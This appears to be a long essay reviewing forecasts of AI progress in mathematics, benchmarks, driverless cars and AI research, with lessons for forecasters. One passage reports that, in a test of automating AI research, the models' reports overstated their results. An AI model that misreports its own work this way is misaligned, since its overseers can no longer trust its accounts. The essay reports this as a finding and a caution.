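AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argued in January 2026 that nobody has tested the paradox. A fair test would need a sample of all tasks, but researchers talk mostly about tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. Nobody discusses tic-tac-toe, which is easy for both, and few serious researchers work on predicting stock prices, which is hard for both. *Moravec’s Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* similarly says that people remember the tasks on which humans and machines differ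 because they are surprising.

These are good objections to the paradox as a general law. But *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* also called AI reasoning in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research "still very much unsolved", and eight months later OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes. Its suggestion that a lack of reliable feedback may limit AI reasoning has held up better. Mathematicians can often supply such feedback by the million, but lawyers can't. This explains, without appealing to evolution, why AI became strong at mathematics early.

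Within mathematics, the paradox hardly applies. Models could solve nearly all the problems in MATH before they solved any famous open problem, and OpenAI's model still failed on most of the open problems it tried in October. Erdil himself rejects the idea that what is hard for humans is unrelated to what is hard for machines. The researchers surveyed in 2023 ordered the mathematical tasks correctly and misjudged only how far apart they were.

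### Requiring every human skill

Litt told Be Giant that he made his bet because the models already had far more knowledge than any mathematician but weren't doing very good mathematics. A person with that knowledge almost certainly would be, so he concluded that the models were missing something. The inference was sound, but the gaps were easier to fill than he expected, and some didn't matter. In his February essay, excerpted by Marginal Revolution, he added that his misjudgment showed more in the mood of his comments than in their content, which was mostly cautious.

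Kevin Buzzard made the same kind of argument about care. In July 2026 he told Fortune that AI couldn't yet write a delicate 150-page proof. Such a proof takes hundreds of steps, and language models tend to cover gaps with plausible filler because, unlike a human colleague, they have no reputation to lose. Seven weeks later OpenAI published its 166-page Navier–Stokes proof. Fear of embarrassment makes people careful, but there turned out to be other ways to make a model careful.

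In August 2026, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", while accepting that they produced results at the level of PhD researchers. The comparison with experienced mathematicians may well have been true of the whole job, which includes teaching, choosing questions and building theories, but it was a poor guide to whether AI would soon prove a major theorem.

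The MATH benchmark is an exception, because a human habit, writing out the working, did turn out to be necessary there. It had lowered the best model's score in 2021, but it was part of the method behind Minerva's record a year later, and reasoning models depend on it. So forecasters can't dismiss human skills in general. For each one, they would have to ask whether a machine needs it for the task and whether training could produce it.

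People who kept the longer list also have a defence. Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, describes one of his own theorems. As soon as he had the right definitions, he knew it was true and easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it ought to exist. If much of mathematics is like this, Litt's list may still be right for that part of the work, and the forecasts were wrong only about proving theorems. This view of mathematics left Bessis better prepared than most for machines that prove theorems, but he too writes that he is "stunned by the timeline".

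### Trusting a short or flat record

How flat a record looks depends on the scale. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about the prospects for advanced AI, reviews his forecasts of 2025 and lists misjudging scale among his mistakes. He says he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise in a score from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, and had treated it as more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

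The arithmetic is easier with odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Going from 2% to 4% multiplies the odds by 2.0, going from 10% to 20% by 2.3, and going from 10% to 12% by only 1.2. Test scores often follow an S-shaped curve, where the odds grow by a steady factor but the percentage barely moves at first.

Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated two GPT-2 scores linearly in percentage points, which implied that reaching 40% on MATH would take 26 tenfold increases in model size. On the odds scale, the same scores imply about ten. Ten was still out of reach, so a better scale wouldn't have fixed the forecast.

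Todd's other explanation is that he often set his forecasts halfway between the old pace of progress and the faster pace since 2024, because in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. In August 2025 he expected the best score on FrontierMath to be 32% at the end of 2026. It was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by December 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having real insight. He now calls that estimate "woefully off".

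AI researchers had not brought forward their forecasts for open problems by December 2024, three months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Todd reports a survey of more than 1,000 researchers that month, in which the median date for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054, four years later than in the 2023 survey. As late as April 2026, Quanta Magazine accurately wrote that no single AI result was a world-beating breakthrough, but the unit distance result came the following month.

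Simon and Newell made the opposite mistake, taking a short record as a sign of fast progress. A short record therefore justifies wide uncertainty in both directions. A long record of little progress, however, is often good evidence that progress will stay slow. For example, people who thought in 2016 that machines wouldn't be wiring houses by now were right.

### Ignoring that money and effort would rise

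The MATH record that forecasters saw in 2021 came from a university group working with small models. Google then spent far more, training a much larger model on mathematical text and having it attempt each problem many times. The forecasters knew that companies might spend more on larger models, but apparently missed that one might spend heavily on mathematics in particular.

The base rates for the Millennium Prize Problems have the same weakness. In most of Mayland's 700 problem-years, a few people were working on each problem. If all of OpenAI's 10,000 or so agents worked on Navier–Stokes for the full 88 hours, they put in about 880,000 hours, or 440 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a mathematician's, but a rate measured per calendar year can't account for a change in effort this large.

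Money probably also explains why general-purpose models beat dedicated provers, a question the Bitter Lesson leaves open. A company that builds a prover has to recover the cost from people who want proofs. A general-purpose model makes money by writing software and answering questions, and its mathematical ability costs comparatively little extra. This income grew faster than forecasters expected. Todd notes that superforecasters predicted the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would be $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it had reached $100 billion by July.

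Christiano, by contrast, expected labs to raise the computing power used for theorem proving by several orders of magnitude, but he gave AI only an 8% chance of winning IMO gold. The researchers surveyed in 2023 likewise ranked the cost of computing as the most important influence on past progress, yet estimated that AI was 27 years from solving a major open problem. Forecasters could recognize that spending on computing mattered without knowing what it would achieve.

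### Taking the criteria for the capability

No AI result in 2025 counted as gold under the rules of the IMO Grand Challenge or of the Metaculus question about an open-source AI. A forecaster could therefore be right about either question and still be badly wrong about what AI could do.

The prize rules widen the gap. Todd joined the panel that forecast the Millennium Prize Problems, and his 7% for December 2027 appears to be his answer to its question. The two-year wait makes a yes by that date nearly impossible, so 7% was too high under the rules. Todd still counts it as a bad miss, but because he had underestimated the AI. Mayland's 2% will score better, but it came mostly from reading the rules closely, so it is weak evidence of what he expected AI to do by then.

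Litt, by contrast, conceded early. He could do this because the terms Besiroglu posted relied on his own judgment, not a journal's acceptance. The MATH contest, with its loose rules, doesn't fit either.

### Whether "misjudged the route" is a fair charge

Most of these forecasters never named a method. The surveys asked only for dates, and the superforecasters' 2.3% came without reasons. Only Simon and Newell, Gowers, the supporters of formal proof, and some of the people who discussed the IMO and the prize problems clearly committed in advance to a kind of machine.

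A forecast that names no method still sets an upper limit on the probability of each method. The chance that a language model wins IMO gold by 2025 can't be higher than the chance that any AI does, so someone who gave 2.3% to any AI gave at most 2.3% to the route that worked. The low forecasts therefore show that people underrated that route, whatever method they had in mind, but not that they expected a different one. There is much less evidence for that second claim.

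The choice of which forecasts to count is a bigger problem for the general impression that forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what the site considers the loudest public predictions about AI. By September, five of the 11 had been settled, and only the one about IMO gold had come true. The other four were too optimistic, including the claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd looked at superforecasters, researchers and panels and found that almost all of them had expected slower progress than occurred. Both lists are accurate, but they disagree because Todd's consists of median estimates rather than bold claims by famous people.

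A mathematics forecast that misses by decades makes a better story than one that comes out about right. Few people will retell the example in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, where the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40% and the result was 40.7%.

Nor are the eight cases eight separate pieces of evidence. If the errors in n forecasts all have correlation r with each other, together they are worth about

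> n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasts. With eight forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8. Nobody can measure r here, but it must be substantial, because most of the forecasts since 2021 depended on a single question, how fast language models would improve. Simon and Newell's miss is more independent, and it went the other way.

Anyone who knows the outcome can find a fault in a forecast that missed it, so the six errors in the table could be products of hindsight. Simon and Newell avoided most of them and were still 58 years out. It is fairer to judge forecasters by what they could have known, and by that standard each later group has a weaker excuse. The MATH contest forecasters of 2021 have a good one, because they had so few scores to go on. The superforecasters of 2022 had four months to take account of Minerva. The panel members who wrote in 2025 that the Millennium problems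 would need an entirely new design did so weeks after language models had reached gold level by writing proofs in prose.

### People who were near the mark

Some forecasters came close. To judge whether they deserve credit, it helps to check whether the cause they named produced the result and whether the same reasoning was right about anything else.

Erdil does well on both. He expected abstract reasoning to come early, partly because labs could produce the data for it, and by the same argument he expected software engineering to come early and plumbing late. But he gave no date or probability, so his forecast was hard to prove wrong. Steinhardt's 2022 forecast of the following year's MATH score was also well reasoned, since several of the improvements he listed happened.

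Szegedy had good reasons for wanting a machine to learn from ordinary mathematical writing, but he was lucky that another method arrived when he predicted. The commenter who predicted a score of 35 at the IMO was luckier still, because he expected a set of specialised solvers to achieve it, and Lipton's date for the Riemann hypothesis was pure luck.

Demis Hassabis, whose estimate for a prize problem was nearly right, knew what his own company was working on, an advantage the others lacked. Todd finds that leaders of AI companies were generally a little too optimistic, and that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. They are worth listening to because they see unreleased models, but they also have a commercial interest in sounding confident. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics.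 The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

Terence Tao predicted in 2023 that AI of 2026 would be a "trustworthy co-author". AI Beat (2026), an anonymous blog, checked the prediction in March 2026 and found AI trustworthy only for well-defined retrieval tasks whose results a mathematician could verify at once. It also reported no peer-reviewed case of AI contributing a new insight to a problem that resisted standard techniques. By November, Levent Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis together, which is close to co-authorship in the ordinary sense. Tao deserves credit for the date and for expecting people and AI to work together, but not for the route, which his phrase doesn't specify.

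Gowers had been wrong about the date in 2017 but was more careful by August 2026. He opened his post on what language models were good at with a note to anyone reading it in the distant future, "a month from now, say", because he expected their abilities to keep changing quickly. OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes solution 27 days later.

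## Whether forecasts of other capabilities go wrong in the same way

All eight of those forecasts were about mathematics, so they can't show whether people make the same mistakes when forecasting other subjects. Several groups have scored forecasts about AI in general and about technologies unrelated to AI.

### One-year forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to predict the state of AI a year later. Epoch AI compared 421 people's forecasts with what happened. The respondents were unusual in that most were early in their careers and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. The table shows their median forecasts for five tests. o3 is a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December 2024, and its scores appeared on the survey page some weeks after the survey opened.

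| Test | Best score at the time | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairs to real Python software | 55%, or 72% with o3 | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, tasks from professional security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple jobs on a desktop computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
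| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |

FrontierMath, the only mathematics test in the set, was one of the two that the forecasters predicted almost exactly. People therefore do not always underestimate AI's progress in mathematics. These forecasters had an advantage over the 2021 MATH forecasters, because o3 had just shown what a reasoning model could do with hard problems.

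Forecasters badly underestimated progress on Cybench, missing by 20 points. Epoch AI read the few dozen written reasons and found two likely causes. Some forecasters said the test looked hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Others thought labs would keep quiet about high scores, since a model that does well on Cybench might also be good at cyberattacks. The second belief is about what labs would publish, not how good the models would be. Forecasters expected the odds of solving a Cybench task to triple, but they rose more than eightfold. The OSWorld forecast also looks worse when measured in odds, with an expected rise of 4.6 times and an actual rise of about eight.

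Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-Bench Verified. Some argued that scores usually rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. The argument was sound, but scores rose more slowly than they expected that year.

The same people did worse outside the benchmarks. Although they were probably more bullish about AI than almost anyone else, they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and it was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

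### Forecasts that ran too high

In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger set of AI questions from Metaculus, with prize money. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 had clear answers. The analysis measured where each outcome fell within the crowd's range of predictions. If a crowd has no bias, a tenth of outcomes should fall below its 10th percentile, half below its median, and so on. The 69 outcomes as a whole fit that pattern.

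The crowd's forecasts didn't fit the outcomes once the analyst sorted them by subject. The crowd had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated both computing power and the number of papers researchers would publish, and these opposite errors had cancelled out. When the crowd expected too much, it often missed by a wide margin. The true value fell below the crowd's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th, although the second range should hold four times as many outcomes.

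The overestimates may be weak evidence about AI itself. One set of questions tracked the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest have none of the chips used to train AI. The paper counts covered periods of about six months, so conference deadlines may have affected them more than the growth of the field did. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, or very soon after.

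The Hypermind contest that produced the bad MATH forecast shows the same split on a smaller scale. Its forecasters expected models to score 57.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but models reached about 68%. Progress on recognising actions in video was also somewhat faster than they predicted. The fourth question was about small pictures that an attacker has altered, too slightly for a person to notice, in the way most likely to make a program mislabel them, such as by calling a frog a ship. The forecasters expected the best program to label 70.4% of these pictures correctly by June 2022. Its score was lower, but within the range they considered possible.

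The clearest overestimates are from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in its questions about two climate technologies: hydrogen made with renewable electricity and machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air.

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters | Specialists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

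Superforecasters' estimates of captured carbon dioxide were off by a factor of 32, and specialists' by a factor of 60. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate. Trusting specialists more because of their AI forecasts would have led to worse forecasts on hydrogen.

### Short and long horizons

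The evidence that distant forecasts are less accurate is weak, though one would expect them to be. Open Philanthropy's analyst found no strong sign that the crowd was less accurate on questions about two years away than on those less than a year away. The 2021 MATH forecast was off by 38 points after ten months, while the FrontierMath forecast was right after a year.

A better explanation for the difference is whether a new method arrived between the forecast and the result. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests in one score. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length. A forecast that extended the old trend would have been about 8 points too low after one year and 24 after three. The FrontierMath forecasters made their predictions just after this change, and the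 MATH forecasters made theirs just before researchers published two new ways of prompting a model. Long-range forecasts are less accurate mainly because they leave more time for new methods to appear.

This can't explain the error on hydrogen, where forecasters expected a change that didn't happen. For slow-moving quantities, assuming that the current trend would continue did very well. In the 2022 tournament, even the median of everyone's answers didn't beat that assumption, though it was much more accurate than a typical individual's answer.

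### What mathematics had in its favour

Mathematics probably suited AI because computers can often check the answers, all the work happens in text, and a failed attempt does little harm.

Checking and cheap attempts work together. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

> 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300 attempts. But those attempts will contain about three right answers and 297 wrong ones, so the method is only useful if something can tell them apart.

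Epoch AI has some indirect evidence that the number of attempts a model gets matters. It checked four measures for a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models and found one on every measure except WeirdML. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning tasks on which a model gets only five tries to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at conditions like these. This is weak evidence because it rests on one measure and one possible explanation.

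The scored forecasts allow a rough comparison.

| Case | Checkable by computer | Wholly in text | Cheap to retry | Progress against forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Yes | Yes | Yes | Much faster |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slightly slower |
| OSWorld | Yes | No | Yes | Faster |
| Altered images | Yes | No | Yes | Slightly slower |
| Green hydrogen and air capture | Yes | No | No | Much slower |

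A task doesn't have to be in text, since models tested on OSWorld have to operate a computer screen. How easy it is to try again best distinguishes the cases. It isn't practical, for example, to build 300 hydrogen plants to find one that works. The altered images are unusual because the attacker can also make many attempts easily, and can search each better defence for new weaknesses.

SWE-Bench Verified has all three features, and AI scores on it still came in below the forecast. The features help predict how fast a capability will improve, but the size of a forecast error also depends on what forecasters already expect. By the end of 2024, everyone in the survey knew that AI was getting good at code. The features are most useful in subjects where people haven't noticed them yet, as most people hadn't in research mathematics in 2022.

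### Driverless cars

The expert panel that forecast the Millennium Prize Problems also forecast the share of American ride-hailing trips taken in self-driving cars with nobody ready to take over. That share was 0.27% at the end of 2024. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts' median forecast for 2027 was 7.3%, while Dan Mayland's was 2.2%. For 2030, Mayland forecast 17.3%, while Aigazine reports that the panel forecast 20%.

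Mayland's numbers come from doubling the share every year:

> 0.27% × 2³ = 2.2%, and 0.27% × 2⁶ = 17.3%.

The experts' 7.3% is what 0.27% becomes if it triples every year for three years (0.27% × 3³ = 7.3%). Growth would then have to slow to about 40% a year to reach 20% in 2030. Either the panel expected rapid growth followed by a slowdown or, more likely, its members didn't check the two answers against each other.

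Waymo, the company behind nearly all of these rides, was giving about 150,000 a week in late 2024. Fortune reported in November 2026 that it was giving more than half a million. If the total number of ride-hailing trips hasn't changed much, the driverless share is now about 0.9%. Doubling every year would have brought it to 1.1% by now, and tripling to 2.4%. The average share over 2027 would have to be eight times today's to reach the experts' figure.

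Then, on 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides throughout the country, though its cars still work on city streets. Mayland had allowed for this sort of setback when he made his forecast, listing an accident followed by a reaction from regulators as one way he could be wrong. He pointed out that a single flat year matters a great deal when growth is exponential, and on his path it would cut the 2030 figure in half, to under 9%.

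A prover that fails 299 times and succeeds once has still produced a proof, because the failed attempts can be discarded. A self-driving car's failures all count, so more rides mean more incidents. If one ride in a million ended with the car driving into a construction site, a service giving half a million rides a week would have such an incident about every two weeks, and those rare failures are what regulators see.

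Mayland thought many experts had assumed that driverless cars would spread as fast as AI was improving. He argued that AI's abilities grow quickly but take longer to put to use, because companies have to build the cars and deal with one city's rules after another. Specialists in the field have been pushing their forecasts later. In *Where to next?*, a survey of experts by the consulting firm McKinsey, the expected date for large-scale robotaxi service around the world moved from 2029 to 2030, and the date for city pilots of privately owned self-driving cars moved from 2030 to 2032. Over the same few years, forecasts for mathematics moved earlier nearly every time forecasters were asked.

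The panel was too cautious about mathematics and, so far, too hopeful about cars. Mayland's 2030 forecasts differed from the panel's in the right direction on mathematics and were probably better on cars too, because for each question he asked what would have to happen in the world before the answer became yes.

### AI research

The other unresolved case, research on training AI models, is much closer to mathematics. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested that this research could soon see a burst of results like the one in mathematics. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code. This loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next.

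The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the later model. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities when the loss is between 0.70 and 0.68, and thinks a "similar avalanche" of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

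The evaluation organisation METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and under five months at the new one, so the forecast date depends heavily on which line is used.

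The break may have a mundane explanation. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described the model of around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. If a company fixed an old problem, applied the improvements it had saved up and then used computing power it already had, its progress would show the same break, but the pace wouldn't last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the break is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test data are limited.

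Loss also measures progress from only one method, pretraining. Mowshowitz observes that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from work done after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, largely because of reinforcement learning. Anyone who had forecast mathematical ability from loss alone in 2024 would have missed the reasoning models, and therefore the Olympiad gold. Kaplan (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent tool for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but also notes that it leaves out later gains.

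The loss can also break from its trend without a matching break in the capability indexes, as happened in 2026. METR researchers hypothesize that this is because models differ in how well they use longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

More direct evidence comes from asking models to do the research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' reports overstated their results. In a related trial by the AI company Prime Intellect,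 models without internet access tried to speed up a training task. None found a fundamentally new method, and the ingredients that worked all resembled ones in the literature.

These results are weak evidence that models can't invent training methods. OpenAI's model solved about 9% of the open problems it tried in October. If models had the same success rate at inventing training methods, two attempts would both fail 83% of the time. Much of the October mathematics also recombined known techniques, yet it settled famous problems. The test does show that a model can't yet invent training methods reliably, and that someone has to check its account of how the work went.

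METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used evidence from inside the company and found that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing research work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation for the speed-up in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that has run since 2024. Progress in OpenAI's models also sped up about twofold in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody attributed that to AI doing research. Anthropic may have had the same gain from reinforcement learning a year later.

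In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes the best case that mathematics is a preview of AI development. He accepts Ord's point that AI has shown little sign of asking deep new questions, but argues that this matters less for AI research. Mathematicians value a theory above a long list of settled conjectures because they want to understand, whereas an AI lab wants a recipe that trains a better model and doesn't much care why it works. Current models are good at trying huge numbers of plausible ideas, many borrowed from neighbouring fields.

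Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees that models will be superhuman at the engineering within a few years, but does not think this will make them different in kind. He expects the shortage to move from people who can run experiments to people with good ideas. He and Patel disagree mainly about whether searching widely is enough to find those ideas. In mathematics it often was, which favours Patel, and Litt's bet is a reason not to assume that lacking a human skill will hold a machine back.

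AI research has two of the three helpful features, since a training run returns a number and the work is mostly code. It is weaker on the third because attempts can be slow and expensive. A proof in the October release cost perhaps $100 to $1,000, while a single large pretraining run takes three or four months, according to outside estimates that gw cites. Small experiments cost far less. At $5,000 each, a lab could run 4,000 of them, the number of open problems OpenAI tried, for $20 million, which the largest companies could easily afford. But an idea that helps a small model may not help a big one, and finding out requires an expensive run. On balance, progress should be much faster than it has been for cars. A burst as sudden as the one in mathematics is possible in 2027, but the evidence so far isn't enough to predict a date.

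### Rules for making such forecasts

Forecasters can estimate the date and the method separately by listing each method that might work, giving each a probability, and combining the probabilities. If three independent methods have a 10%, 15% and 5% chance of working by a given date, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.95, or 27%. A forecaster who considered only the most likely method would say 15%. Methods often depend on the same thing, such as money or computing power, which makes the combined chance lower. Judging by the loss figures, a forecaster who followed only pretraining would have seen nothing happen from 2023 to late 2025, while reinforcement learning was changing what models could do.

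Forecasts based on a short record need a wider range in both directions. The MATH crowd's 2021 range was far too narrow, and the carbon-capture forecasters, judging a young industry, expected at least 32 times too much. METR's steep line is based on the few models OpenAI has trained since February 2026, so the range for reaching a loss of 0.70 has to include both five months and three years. For something that people must build and license, though, it is hard to forecast better than by extending a long trend, and Mayland did little more than that with driverless cars.

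Forecasters should separate whether AI can do something from whether it will count under a question's rules. Some people lowered their Cybench forecasts because they thought labs wouldn't report their scores. Another question in the same survey, about how persuasive OpenAI would rate its models, was never resolved because the company dropped the category. The Clay Institute's two-year wait meant that the answer to the panel's 2027 question hardly depended on mathematics. Forecasters can keep the two questions separate by giving the chance that AI achieves the result by the deadline and the chance that it then counts under the rules in time. If these are 50% and 30%, the forecast for the official question is 15%. A reader who sees only the 15% may think the forecaster doubts the AI, and nobody will be able to tell afterwards which of the two estimates was wrong.
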